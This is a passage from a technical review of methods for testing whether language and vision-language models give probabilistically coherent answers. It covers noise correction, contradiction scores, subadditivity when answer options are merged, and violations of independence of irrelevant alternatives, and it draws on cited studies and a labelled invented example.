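The written answer may also be more stable than the first-token choice. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which, when the two disagreed, written answers changed less under reordering.

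Estimating an answer's probability by sampling takes many requests. If the true probability is 0.5, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.16. A single sample is even less reliable and can make a coherent model look inconsistent. Suppose such a model answers "yes" to a statement with probability 0.6 and to its negation with probability 0.4. If a tester samples each answer once, the model will give the same answer to both questions 48 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.4 for two "yes" answers and 0.4 × 0.6 for two "no" answers). To score choices, a tester should therefore use the most frequent answer over many samples, or the most probable answer if the model's probabilities are available.

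Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models the same benchmark questions ten times and counted an answer as stable if the model gave it at least nine times. Llama-3-8B gave stable answers to 53 per cent of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, but to only 11 per cent at 1.0. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the share fell only from 98 to 94 per cent. Stable answers were not always correct. Mixtral-8x7B gave stable answers to 99 per cent of the questions at the lower temperature, and 71 per cent of those answers were correct. These models are old, but temperature would affect a contradiction count in the same way for any model that samples its answers.

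The right readout depends on the purpose of the test. If software will act on first-token probabilities, a tester should test those, however unreliable they are. Whichever readout the tester chooses, it is important to use it for every question in the set and to report it.

### Repeating identical requests

Hosted models often return different probabilities when a request is repeated. In the study by Li and colleagues, Jev returned identical probabilities for 39 per cent of repeated requests, with an average difference of 0.012. Local models can vary too. Li and colleagues also ran Qwen3.8-27B locally, using the first-token readout, which involves no random sampling, and it returned identical probabilities on 76 per cent of repeats. Rajput and colleagues found that processing several requests together shifted another local model's scores by up to 0.06.

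The repeats should be spread through the experiment, since a provider may update a model while the test is running. Rajput and colleagues shuffled all their requests, stopped the run if the model's version changed, and repeated the original questions at the end to check for drift. Each question also needs its own request. If a generative model can see its earlier answers, the test instead measures whether it stays consistent within a conversation.

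Repeats measure random variation but not sensitivity to wording, so a careful design also includes rewordings that leave the logic unchanged. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), a test of social bias, a two-way choice changed at least once across five equivalent wordings in 17.1 per cent of cases. The study then compared three wordings with three identical requests, since five wordings give more opportunities for a change than three repeats do. A tester can check negation in a similar way. Suppose the probability of "Ana did not write it" differs from its required value by no more than the probabilities of two equivalent wordings of "Ana wrote it" differ from each other. The discrepancy may then have little to do with the word "not".

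### The scores

The simplest score for chosen answers is the contradiction rate:

contradiction rate = checks violated / checks that apply

Monotonicity requires a model to answer "yes" to "Ana or Ben" only if it answered "yes" to "Ana". A model that answers "no" to everything therefore never triggers the check, and it would get a perfect score if the denominator included such cases as passes.

When the answers are probabilities, the natural score is the distance from the required value. If s is the probability of "yes" to a statement and n is the probability of "yes" to its negation, the departure from negation complementarity is |s + n − 1|. Li and colleagues average this within each item and then across items, so that items with more usable pairs do not count for more. The signed average of s + n − 1 is also worth reporting because it shows any overall lean towards "yes" or "no". If one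 pair sums to 1.10 and another to 0.90, the absolute average is 0.10 but the signed average is zero, which indicates scatter with no overall lean.

The same-side rate is the share of pairs for which

(s − 0.5)(n − 0.5) > 0

The violation rate counts pairs in which the probabilities of a statement and its negation are both above one half or both below it, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 would accept or reject both. It can rank pairs differently from the absolute departure, which measures how far the two probabilities are from summing to one. For example, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.30 miss that total by 0.20 but aren't counted as a violation, while 0.52 and 0.51 miss it by only 0.03 and are counted because both are above one half.

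For regrouped lists, Noh and colleagues use the total variation distance. Let p(B) be the probability of an option B in the new question and P(B) the sum of the original probabilities of everything B contains. Then

distance = ½ × the sum over all B of |p(B) − P(B)|

In the Madagascar example, a coherent model would give 0.05 to Atlantic, 0.90 to "Indian or Pacific" and 0.05 to Arctic. If the model gives 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 instead, the differences are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.15. The distance is half their sum, 0.30, which is how much probability would have to move between options to make the answer coherent. Without halving, the sum would count that probability twice, once for the option that loses it and once for the option that gains it. When a tester drops an option, the same formula applies after rescaling the remaining original probabilities to sum to one.

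A stricter score is the share of sets whose chosen answers cannot all be true in any single state of the world. With three exclusive names, there are only three states to check, one per author. This score counts violations that checks on pairs miss. For example, if a model answers "no" to Ana, "no" to Ben and "no" to Carl, no two answers conflict, but the three cannot all be true.

When exactly one of three names is correct, a coherent but uncertain model can answer "no" to all three, because it may consider each less than 50 per cent likely. A test of coherence should therefore check whether any probability distribution could have produced the choices. Longer sets also fail more often. If each of ten independent checks fails 5 per cent of the time, about 40 per cent of sets contain at least one failure, so whole-set scores are comparable only between sets of the same size and design.

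Questions from the same item tend to fail together, so treating every pair as independent would usually make the confidence intervals for all these scores too narrow. Li et al. and Rajput et al. both calculate their intervals by resampling whole items.

### Removing the noise

Li and colleagues estimate the noise floor for negation from two identical runs, by averaging

|(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2

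where the subscripts refer to the first and second runs. The systematic part of the violation appears in both runs and cancels, leaving only noise. The difference contains noise from two runs, which makes its typical size √2 times that of one run, and dividing by √2 corrects for this. The result is exact if the noise is independent and follows a normal distribution, and approximate otherwise.

Subtracting the noise floor from the measured violation can hide a real violation, because the measurements are absolute values. Suppose the true violation is 0.3 and noise always moves an answer up or down by 0.3, with equal chance. The measured violation is then either 0 or 0.6, with an average of 0.3. The average size of the noise is also 0.3, so subtracting it gives zero.

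Subtracting the average repeat difference can also overstate a violation when one question is noisier than the other. Suppose a model has no true violation, and noise moves its answer to one question up or down by 0.3 and its answer to the other up or down by 0.1. The two answers then differ by 0.2 or 0.4, which averages 0.3. Repeating the first question gives differences of 0 or 0.6, averaging 0.3, and repeating the second gives 0 or 0.2, averaging 0.1. The average repeat difference is therefore 0.2, and subtracting it from 0.3 leaves a false violation of 0.1. Rajput and colleagues found this kind of upward bias when they applied a plain subtraction to artificial data with no true effect.

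Their solution is to square first. If d is the difference between the answers to two questions, and r and q are the differences between repeats of each one, the squared excess is

d² − (r² + q²)/2

Variances of independent noise add, so on average this equals the square of the true violation. In the last example, d² averages 0.10, r² averages 0.18 and q² averages 0.02, which gives an excess of zero. In the earlier example, the squared measurement averages 0.18, of which noise contributes 0.09. The remaining 0.09 is the square of the true violation, 0.3. Rajput and colleagues apply the formula to changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds between two options, but it works equally well for probabilities.

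The excess for a single item can be negative. Replacing negative values with zero would bring back the upward bias, so a tester should keep them, average over all items and take the square root only at the end. The correction removes only what varies between repeats. If a model returns probabilities to two decimal places, rounding may produce the same small violation every time, which the correction would not remove.

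Violation scores sometimes need a separate baseline for order sensitivity. Noh and colleagues averaged answers to the original question over three orders but asked each variant in only one, so even a model that was coherent on average would show some violation. They estimated the violation due to order from the distance between single-order answers and their average. It was about 3 of the 15 points of violation for the smallest d3 model. For Qwen3-VL-2B, a language model that reads images, it was about 15 of the 22 points under a first-token readout of the option letters, so most of that model's apparent failure to add probabilities was sensitivity to order.

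### One item from raw answers to scores

The answers below are invented and concern the unsigned note. Each run averages over all orders of the lists, and the tester runs the whole set twice.

| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana; Ben; Carl | 0.52; 0.28; 0.20 | 0.48; 0.32; 0.20 | 0.50; 0.30; 0.20 |
| Ana; "Ben or Carl" | 0.64; 0.36 | 0.58; 0.42 | 0.61; 0.39 |
| Ana; Ben (Carl dropped) | 0.70; 0.30 | 0.66; 0.34 | 0.68; 0.32 |
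| Ana wrote it | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Ana did not write it | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Ben wrote it | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Ben did not write it | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Carl wrote it | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Carl did not write it | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The model chooses Ana from all three lists, which satisfies the merging and dropping rules. It answers "yes" to Ana and "no" to Ben and Carl, in agreement with the lists. Its only contradiction is also answering "yes" to "Ana did not write it". Seven checks apply: one for merging, one for dropping, three for negation, one for accepting at most one name, and one for agreement between the yes/no answers and the list. The model fails one of them, so the contradiction rate is 1/7, or about 14 per cent. It gives the same answer to both questions in one of the three negation pairs, so the same-side rate is 1/3. The set also fails the whole-set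 test because no author fits all nine answers.

All of these failures depend on one probability of 0.52, and a slightly different answer would remove them. The probabilities give a fuller picture:

| Relation | Departure in run 1 | Departure in run 2 | Average | Product of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, Ana | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.08 | 0.0055 |
| Negation, Ben | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.0001 |
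| Negation, Carl | +0.04 | 0.00 | +0.02 | 0.0000 |
| Three names sum to one | +0.18 | +0.10 | +0.14 | 0.0180 |
| "Ben or Carl" equals its parts | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.11 | 0.0120 |
| Ana after dropping Carl | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.055 | 0.0030 |

The last column is the squared excess, D₁ × D₂, where D₁ and D₂ are the departures in the two runs. This product equals the square of their average minus a quarter of their squared difference. The subtracted term estimates the noise variance of the average, which is half that of a single run.

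For negation, the mean absolute departure of the averaged answers is (0.08 + 0.00 + 0.02)/3, or about 0.033. The three products average 0.0018, whose square root is 0.042. This is larger than 0.033, despite containing less noise, because squaring gives more weight to the one large departure. It should be compared with the root mean square of the averaged departures before correction, which is 0.048.

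The merge violation is a total variation distance of 0.11 both before and after correction. The distance for dropping Carl also stays the same, at 0.055, while the excess in the three names falls from 0.14 to 0.13. For negation, the noise floor averages 0.028 over the three pairs and the single-run departure averages 0.037, so most of the apparent negation problem on this item could be noise. The merge problem is much less likely to be noise, although one item with two runs is too little evidence to establish either point. Judging by the choices alone, the opposite seemed true, because their only contradiction was in negation.

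### Passing a weak test with empty answers

A model that returns 0.5 for every yes/no question satisfies negation complementarity. It also satisfies monotonicity, because no statement gets a higher probability than a broader one. But its probabilities for three mutually exclusive answers sum to 1.5, when they should sum to at most 1. Checks should therefore be chosen so that no constant answer passes all of them.

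A model can pass even a long list of consistency checks with answers that carry no information. Li and colleagues point out that a model would satisfy every relation in their ten-question set by giving 1/3 to each single label and 2/3 to each negation or pair. On multiple-choice lists, it would also have to give a merged option twice the probability of a single one. A simpler model that divides probability equally among the listed options would give "Ben or Carl" 1/2 instead of 2/3, and the total variation distance of 1/6 would reveal the error. Consistency checks alone cannot detect the first model, so the tester also has to report accuracy or some other measure of information.

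Differences in confidence can distort a comparison between two models. Departures are often small when averages are near 0 or 1, so the more confident model may look more coherent. Li and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison on pairs where the two models' probabilities for the original statement were within 0.10 of each other. Noh and colleagues grouped questions by the probability of the leading option and compared models within each group.

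### Errors that imitate a violation

Several faults in the questions or the software produce the same scores as a failure of logic.

| Fault | How it imitates a violation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Double negative | The model reads "not negative" as "negative" | Repeat the analysis without such labels |
| Unparsed output | The program records a missing answer as "no" | Count it as missing and report how many there were |
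| Little probability on the answer tokens | Rescaling magnifies a small remainder | Record the total and repeat without low totals |
| Letters compared instead of option texts | Every reordering seems to change the answer | Convert letters back to texts before scoring |
| Rounding | A reported 0.00 makes odds infinite or undefined | Add a small constant and try a second value |
| Ties | The program's tie-breaking rule looks like a change of choice | Share credit among the tied options |

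Double negatives are easy to overlook because the question may contain only one "not". Two of the labels that Li and colleagues used, "contradiction" and "negative", already mean that something is false. "The label is not contradiction" is therefore harder to read than "the label is not neutral", and a model that makes errors on it may have trouble with that sentence rather than with negation in general.

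Unparsed outputs distort the results most when they are more common for one kind of question. If a program fails to read long answers to "Ben or Carl" questions and silently discards them, the remaining sample may contain mainly the easy cases. Li and colleagues kept a pair only when both systems had answered both of its questions, so they at least compared the systems on the same questions. Where many answers are missing, the tester should also report the lowest and highest contradiction rates the missing answers allow. For example, if 80 pairs are readable, 8 of those are contradictory, and another 20 pairs are unreadable, the true rate could be anywhere from 8 to 28 per cent.

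## When two answer options are merged into one

A merged option's probability should equal the sum of its members' probabilities. Noh and colleagues tested this with questions about images and found that decision models usually give the merged option less than the sum, and often less than one of its members got alone. One question asks where a guitar is relative to a dog. The smallest d3 model, d3-lite, gave 0.98 to the correct answer, "upper left", and 0.02 to "center" and "bottom right" together. When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, it got only 0.31, and the model chose "center" with the remaining 0.69.

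By monotonicity, the merged option should have had at least 0.98. The model also switched from one of the merged options to an option outside the merge, violating the rule for chosen answers.

The same thing happened with a question about the number of beds in an image. The model gave the correct answer, 1, a probability of 0.95, but gave "1 or 3" only 0.22. It switched to 2, whose probability rose from 0.04 to 0.74. In both items, the model's new answer lies between the two merged options (the centre between two corners, and 2 between 1 and 3). The model might be blending the two descriptions into one. However, Noh and colleagues selected the beds item because its violation was extreme, and two items are too few to establish a pattern.

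### Results for 3,427 merged options

Noh and colleagues drew 150 items from each of seven benchmarks, which include photographs, charts, infographics, web pages and graduate-level problems. Of the 1,050 items, 705 had four options and the rest had three, five or six. They made the eight questions described in the previous section from each item, except that the web-page items had no question with an added option. This gave 8,250 questions.

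Two random pair merges per item gave 2,100 merged options, and random splits gave another 1,327. For each split, the program divided a list of k options into between 2 and k − 1 groups, so at least one group always contained more than one option.

On average, d3-lite gave the merged option a probability 11.5 percentage points lower than the sum of its two members' probabilities in the original question. In 31 per cent of cases, the merged option got at least 5 points less than its more probable member, although an option that covers both answers can't consistently be less probable than either one. Order sensitivity explains little of this, since it accounts for only about 3 of the 15 points of the model's total variation distance.

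The gap would often affect software. If a program accepted any answer with a probability above 0.5, its decision on 18.6 per cent of the merged options would depend on whether it used the merged option's own probability or the sum of its members' probabilities.

The next table gives the average difference, in points, for all five d3 models.

| Parameters | All merged options | Those with the correct answer | Those without it |
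|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | −11.5 | −14.4 | −8.5 |
| 2.2 billion | −9.0 | −12.0 | −6.0 |
| 4.5 billion | −9.3 | −11.9 | −6.8 |
| 8.4 billion | −8.7 | −11.1 | −6.4 |
| 26 billion | −5.4 | −6.7 | −4.0 |

The largest model's gap is less than half the smallest model's, but the gap does not shrink steadily with size. It barely changes between 2.2 and 8.4 billion parameters, and the total variation distance, which counts errors in both directions, is highest at 4.5 billion. With only five models from one family, it is hard to tell whether size or some other difference explains the largest model's smaller gap.

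Merged options that contain the correct answer lose more percentage points of probability, probably in part because they have more to lose. Merged options without the correct answer also lose a large share of the probability they should have. On d3-lite, they got about 0.66 times the sum of their members' probabilities.

A model can make this error even when it answers the original question correctly. Merged options got 11.0 points less than the sum of their members on items where d3-lite answered the original question correctly, compared with 12.2 points less on items it answered wrongly. The share of merged options that fell at least 5 points below a member was slightly higher on the correctly answered items, at 32 per cent against 29. Ordinary training on correct answers does not remove the gap, as the section on methods explains.

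One item asks how many televisions hang on a wall. The correct answer is "0", but d3-lite gave "1" a probability of 0.93. When "1" and "3" were merged into "1 or 3", the merged option received only 0.43, while "0" rose from 0.02 to 0.35 and "2" rose from 0.04 to 0.22. The merge shifted probability toward the correct answer, although it added no information about the image. Because "2", which lies between the merged options, gained less than "0" did, this item counts against the idea that the model blends the merged options.

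The models were more consistent when they were confident, but still not fully consistent. When d3-lite gave its top option a probability of at least 0.9, the average total variation distance was 9.3 points, compared with about 16 to 17 points when it was less confident. For the 26-billion-parameter model, the distance on its most confident answers was 3.1 points.

The word "or" does not seem to be the cause. The distance for d3-lite was 14.8 points with "X or Y", and between 14.1 and 15.1 with three other phrasings, such as "either X or Y" and "one of: X, Y". It rose to 17.9 with a slash, perhaps because a slash has several meanings.

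Noh and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, using the first-token probabilities of the option letters.

| Model | Average difference from the sum | At least 5 points below a member | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | −1.0 | 22.9% | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −7.4 | 31.2% | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −5.8 | 29.7% | 23.4 |

The 2B model's average of −1.0 is close to coherent only because errors in opposite directions cancel. More than a fifth of its merged options fell well below one of their members, so others must have been overvalued. These results are also harder to interpret than those for d3, because order sensitivity accounts for most of the distance (about 14 of the 23 points for the 8B model). The general models are therefore less coherent than the decision models overall, but the evidence that they specifically undervalue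 merged options is weaker.

### Averaging instead of adding

Noh and colleagues looked for a rule that predicts how much probability a merged option will get. They measured an option's strength by dividing its probability by the combined probability of the options that are not being merged. Suppose a model gives 0.64 to A, 0.16 to B and 0.20 to the remaining options together. If A and B are merged, A has a strength of 0.64/0.20 = 3.2, and B has a strength of 0.16/0.20 = 0.8.

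A coherent model gives "A or B" a strength of 3.2 + 0.8 = 4.0, and therefore a probability of 4.0/(4.0 + 1) = 0.80, the sum of the original probabilities of A and B. The researchers compared this prediction with those of three other rules. The first two columns of numbers in the table show each rule's results for the example. The last column shows its average error on d3-lite's real answers, measured as the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual strengths.

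| Rule | Strength of "A or B" | Probability of "A or B" | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Larger of the two | 3.2 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Geometric mean | 1.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The sum, the only coherent rule, gave the worst prediction at all four model sizes reported for this comparison. The geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two strengths) was best for the three smallest models. For the 8.4-billion-parameter model, the arithmetic mean was slightly better.

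The geometric mean has a simple interpretation in terms of how these models work. A d3 model computes a score for each listed option, then converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. Taking the geometric mean of two strengths is therefore the same as averaging two scores. In the example, A's score is 1.39 higher than B's. A coherent score for "A or B" would be

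ln(e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the scores of A and B. This is 0.22 above A's score, whereas the average of the two scores is 0.69 below it.

The result suggests that the models score how well the whole text of an option fits the question, so a wrong alternative lowers the score even though adding it to a correct one with "or" leaves the option logically correct. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because it rests on the models' outputs rather than their internal computations.

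It also leaves large errors. If the logarithms are natural, an average error of 0.54 means that the best rule's estimate of the strength is typically off by a factor of about 1.7. In the guitar item, the arithmetic mean would predict a probability of at least 0.96 for the merged option, far above the actual 0.31. The geometric mean could give 0.31 only if "bottom right" originally had a probability of about 0.0001.

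A simpler explanation, that the model spreads part of its probability evenly over the listed options whatever they are, can explain only some of the gap. Two options in a list of four would get half of that part, while the merged option in a list of three would get a third, so the loss would be a sixth of the part. To lose 11.5 points this way, the model would have to spread 69 per cent of its probability evenly, and no option in the original list could then have a probability above 0.48. But d3-lite's top option averaged about 0.64.

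### Subadditivity in human judgment

People also tend to give a whole less probability than the sum of its parts, a pattern called subadditivity. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

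s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description means listing the cases it covers. "Death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" describes the same event as "death from natural causes", but the longer version brings more cases to mind and so gets more support. The theory also predicts that people's probabilities for a statement and its opposite sum to one, while their separate probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities sum to more than one.

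Support resembles the strength that Noh and colleagues measured, since both determine the odds between an option and its alternatives. But the original support theory would not predict their result. It allows a category described without listing its parts, such as "natural causes", to have less support than those parts combined, but when a description lists its parts, its support equals the sum of theirs. "Upper left or bottom right" lists its parts, so it should have no less support than "upper left" and "bottom right" added together.

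Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory in 1997, after experiments in which people gave "A or B" less probability than the total they gave A and B separately, even though the option named both parts. They suggested that people may mentally combine the parts into one vague category, or start from one part and add too little for the other. The models' results fit the revised theory better than the original.

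The likeness to human judgment is limited. In the human experiments, people usually judge each part in a separate question, so they can overestimate every part. Noh and colleagues took the members' probabilities from a single list of options, where the probabilities always sum to one. The models also go further than subadditivity, which only requires the whole to get less probability than the sum of its parts. Many of the merged options got less probability than a single member.

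The unpacking effect is also missing in the text models that Li and colleagues tested. When exactly one of three labels applies, "the label is X or Y" unpacks "the label is not Z", so support theory predicts that the "X or Y" wording will get a higher probability. Jev gave that wording 0.050 less on average, and Qwen3.8-27B gave it 0.063 less under the first-token readout. Jev did resemble people in that its probabilities for the three labels, asked about separately, summed to more than 1 (1.14), while Qwen's summed to 0.71.

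Psychologists also disagree about the cause of human subadditivity. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes it to random errors rather than unpacking. Suppose people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases and misclassify each case with probability d. Their average estimate of a true probability p is then

(1 − 2d)p + d

If d is 0.1, three equally likely outcomes each get an estimate of about 0.37 instead of 0.33, so the estimates sum to 1.10. The estimates for a statement and its negation still sum to one because their errors cancel.

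This account cannot explain the guitar item. Random error of this kind compresses estimates towards the middle but does not reverse their order on average, so the average estimate for "A or B" would still be at least as high as the average for A. The d3 models also always give the same answer to the same request, so there is no random variation to cause the error.

People's judgments are not always subadditive either. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found both subadditive and superadditive judgments, so people sometimes gave the whole a higher probability than the sum of its parts. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, reported that language models deviate from probability theory in ways that resemble human judgment. Comparing models with people can suggest errors to test for, but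 similar answers are weak evidence that the causes are similar.

### Broad categories and subgroups in text models

The only direct evidence on merged options comes from image questions given to the d3 family and Qwen3-VL. Several studies of text models test related sums, but none merges two options in an ordinary multiple-choice list. In the closest study, by Li and colleagues, both models gave a yes/no statement of the form "X or Y" a lower probability than the sum of their probabilities for X and Y. The gap was 0.137 for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen3.8-27B.

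In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), language models estimated the probability of each outcome of a future event without seeing the other outcomes. For the largest stock market launch by a US AI start-up in 2026, a program randomly assigned the four outcomes to four different models. Their probabilities were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which sum to 2.50. This total shows the risk of combining different models' answers, but not that any one model contradicts itself.

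*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested merged options that have their own names. The study used 2,500 texts, most of them requests to a virtual assistant, with labels at two levels. In one dataset, 150 specific intents such as "pay bill" belong to ten broad domains such as "banking". Joy asked two decision models, Jev and the open model Laya, to choose among the specific labels and, separately, among the broad ones. The probability of a broad label should equal the sum of the probabilities of its specific labels.

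The average total variation distance between the two was 0.22 to 0.35 for Jev, depending on the dataset, and 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya. Order sensitivity could explain much of Laya's result, because reordering the specific labels alone moved its probabilities by 0.45 to 0.55. Reordering moved Jev's probabilities by only 0.06 to 0.17, so something else must cause most of its disagreement.

One possible source of the disagreement is the category names. Asked about the request "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev gave a probability of 1.00 to the correct specific label, "pay bill". The dataset places that label under "banking", but Jev gave "banking" 0.00 and favoured "utility". A person could easily make the same choice, since an electricity company is a utility. This is a failure of additivity only if the model has information on which labels each category contains, and the broad question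 did not list them. Joy also reports the size of the disagreement but not its direction, so the results do not show whether broad categories systematically get too little probability.

Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, tested a related requirement, the law of total probability, on frontier language models. The parts in this case are groups of people rather than answer options, and the whole is their weighted average. If 60 per cent of a population lives in cities, and a model puts support for a policy at 0.50 in cities and 0.30 elsewhere, its estimate for the whole population should be

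0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.42

An earlier study, *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), describes the same kind of test with a count. If a model reports 100 black men and 102 other men in a sample, its answers are inconsistent if it also reports 300 men in total.

In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, Wolf and colleagues repeatedly split a population into two smaller groups, asked a model about each group, and combined the estimates at every level of detail. They found widespread inconsistencies between levels. They also describe a "macro fallacy", in which estimates built up from small groups often matched human survey data better than the model's direct estimate for the whole population. The models seem to contain useful information about the small groups that their direct estimates don't reflect.

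Joy's results for Jev show a similar pattern. On the dataset with 150 intents, Jev chose the correct specific label for 91.0 per cent of requests but the correct broad domain for only 68.3 per cent. A correct specific label always belongs to the correct domain, so looking up the domain of Jev's specific answer would have given the correct domain at least 91.0 per cent of the time. Laya had the opposite problem on a dataset of factual questions, choosing the correct broad category for 89.2 per cent of them but the correct specific label for only 28.8 per cent. Working out the broad category from the specific labels is therefore not always the better method.

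## When an option is added, removed or replaced by "none of the above"

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that adding a wrong option to a list not change the odds between the options already on it. Rajput and colleagues tested this on Jev 1.13 with 299,463 requests, after pre-registering what would count as a violation. Every kind of option they added changed the odds. One extra option seldom changed Jev's answer, but it changed the probabilities more than repeating the same request did.

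### Five kinds of added option

Jev labeled short texts (messages to a bank, requests to a virtual assistant or news stories). The starting list held only the correct label and its rival, the wrong label with the highest probability in a separate run. The researchers then added a third label and measured how the odds between the first two changed. The results cover only the 647 of 2,500 texts where both the correct label and the rival had a probability of at least 0.05, which are cases where Jev was fairly unsure.

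They report the changes in nats, a unit for odds on a logarithmic scale. A shift of 1 nat multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.72, and a shift of 0.2 nats by about 1.22. If the correct label has a probability of 0.70 and the rival 0.30, a shift of 0.3 nats either raises the 0.70 to 0.76 or lowers it to 0.63. A shift of 1 nat raises it to 0.86 or lowers it to 0.46.

The table shows the typical shift on the bank and assistant texts after the noise correction described earlier. The noise was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. A positive average means the odds moved towards the correct label. The last two columns cover only the bank texts.

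| Added option | Typical shift (nats) | Average shift (nats) | Probability it received | Texts on which Jev's answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label from an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Label similar to the correct one | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Label similar to the rival | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | 1.3% | 5.4% |
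| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | 10.4% | 14.7% |

Even adding a news topic to a list of bank labels shifted the odds by 0.20 nats, although Jev gave the topic only 0.1 per cent probability, which is too little to explain a shift that large. The shifts went in different directions on different texts and mostly cancelled out, so accuracy hardly changed. It was 85.5 per cent with two options and between 85.3 and 86.1 per cent with three.

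About 1 per cent of answers changed when the same request was repeated, compared with 5 to 6 per cent when an ordinary label was added. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect, because a text was included in the larger figure if its answer changed in either of two orders.

The shifts come from the list of options itself, not from the wording of the labels or from other questions in the same request. When the researchers renamed the options "Option 37" and so on, and moved the label text into a description, the shifts were at least as large. Adding up to 128 other questions to the request changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.001.

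### A copy of the wrong answer

Two theories of choice predict different results when a paraphrase of a rival option is added. Under Luce's axiom, every option has a fixed strength, and its probability is its strength divided by the total strength of the list. The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that this gives strange results when one option is nearly a copy of another. The usual example is a commuter who is equally likely to travel by car or by red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, Luce's axiom gives each vehicle a probability of one third, so the chance of taking the car falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

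*RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives an example in which the options are one-word guesses at someone's favourite pet. "Dog" and "cat" each have probability 1/2, but when "feline" is added, all three have probability 1/3.

Tversky proposed a different theory in 1972, elimination by aspects, in which a person picks a feature that matters, such as privacy, rejects every option that lacks it, and repeats this with other features until one option remains. The two buses differ only in colour, so any feature that separates one of them from the car also separates the other. The probability of choosing the car therefore stays at 1/2, and the buses divide the other half.

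In Jev's case, the rival corresponds to the red bus and its paraphrase to the blue bus. The table compares Jev's average probabilities on 547 texts with what each theory predicts for an exact copy.

| | Correct label | Rival | Paraphrase of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Luce's axiom | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
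| Jev | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The correct label lost almost nothing, although Luce's axiom predicts a large loss. The axiom requires the odds between the correct label and the rival to stay at 1.9 to 1 whatever option is added, but they rose to 2.7 to 1. It therefore fails even if the paraphrase is weaker than the original wording.

Elimination by aspects is right or nearly right about the correct label, but it predicts an even split between the rival and its paraphrase, and the paraphrase got only about a third of their combined probability. The mismatch is less serious because a paraphrase is not an exact copy, and a version of the theory that lets the two wordings differ in some features might fit. Jev seems to respond to wording, since the paraphrase scored higher than the original in a quarter of the texts.

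### Longer lists and other models

The shift grows with the length of the list. Rajput and colleagues added up to 253 labels to the two-option list. When the added labels came from unrelated subjects, the typical shift was 0.26 nats at 4 options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. When as many as possible came from the same subject, the typical shift reached 0.80. The unrelated labels also pushed the odds towards the rival on long lists, and accuracy fell from 85.3 to 81.4 per cent.

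The researchers ran the same test on two models on their own computer. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then rescales the scores to sum to one, so its odds should not depend on which other options are listed. Adding one option shifted them by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a language model, was given all the options in its prompt, and the researchers measured the probability it assigned to each label's text. Its odds shifted by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, far more than Jev's.

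Kev-4B's odds were stable, but it was less accurate than Jev when there were many options. On uncertain texts with two options, Kev-4B was right 74.7 per cent of the time and Jev 72.9 per cent. With 255 options, most of them unrelated, Kev-4B's accuracy fell to 57.8 per cent and Jev's to 62.7 per cent. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer also lowered Kev-4B's probability for the correct one, which is the problem with copies that Debreu described.

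Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on Laya, which reads all the options together. They measured the log-odds of the correct option against one fixed wrong option as the list grew. With each doubling of the list, these log-odds rose by 0.24 to 0.54 nats in Laya's raw scores and by 0.80 to 2.07 nats in a version the researchers had trained further.

These figures are not directly comparable with Jev's, because Laya divides its raw scores by a number called a temperature before converting them to probabilities. The retrained version always uses a temperature of 5, so in the probabilities a user sees, its shifts are between 0.16 and 0.41 nats per doubling.

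In the released version, the temperature depends on the number of options, which is enough to violate IIA. On questions about staff requests to a human resources department, the correct option led the rival by an average of 3.6 nats with two options and 4.3 with ten, before the temperature was applied. The temperature falls from 1.91 to 1.00 over that range, so the lead in the returned probabilities grows from about 1.9 to 4.3 nats, raising the typical odds from about 7:1 to about 74:1.

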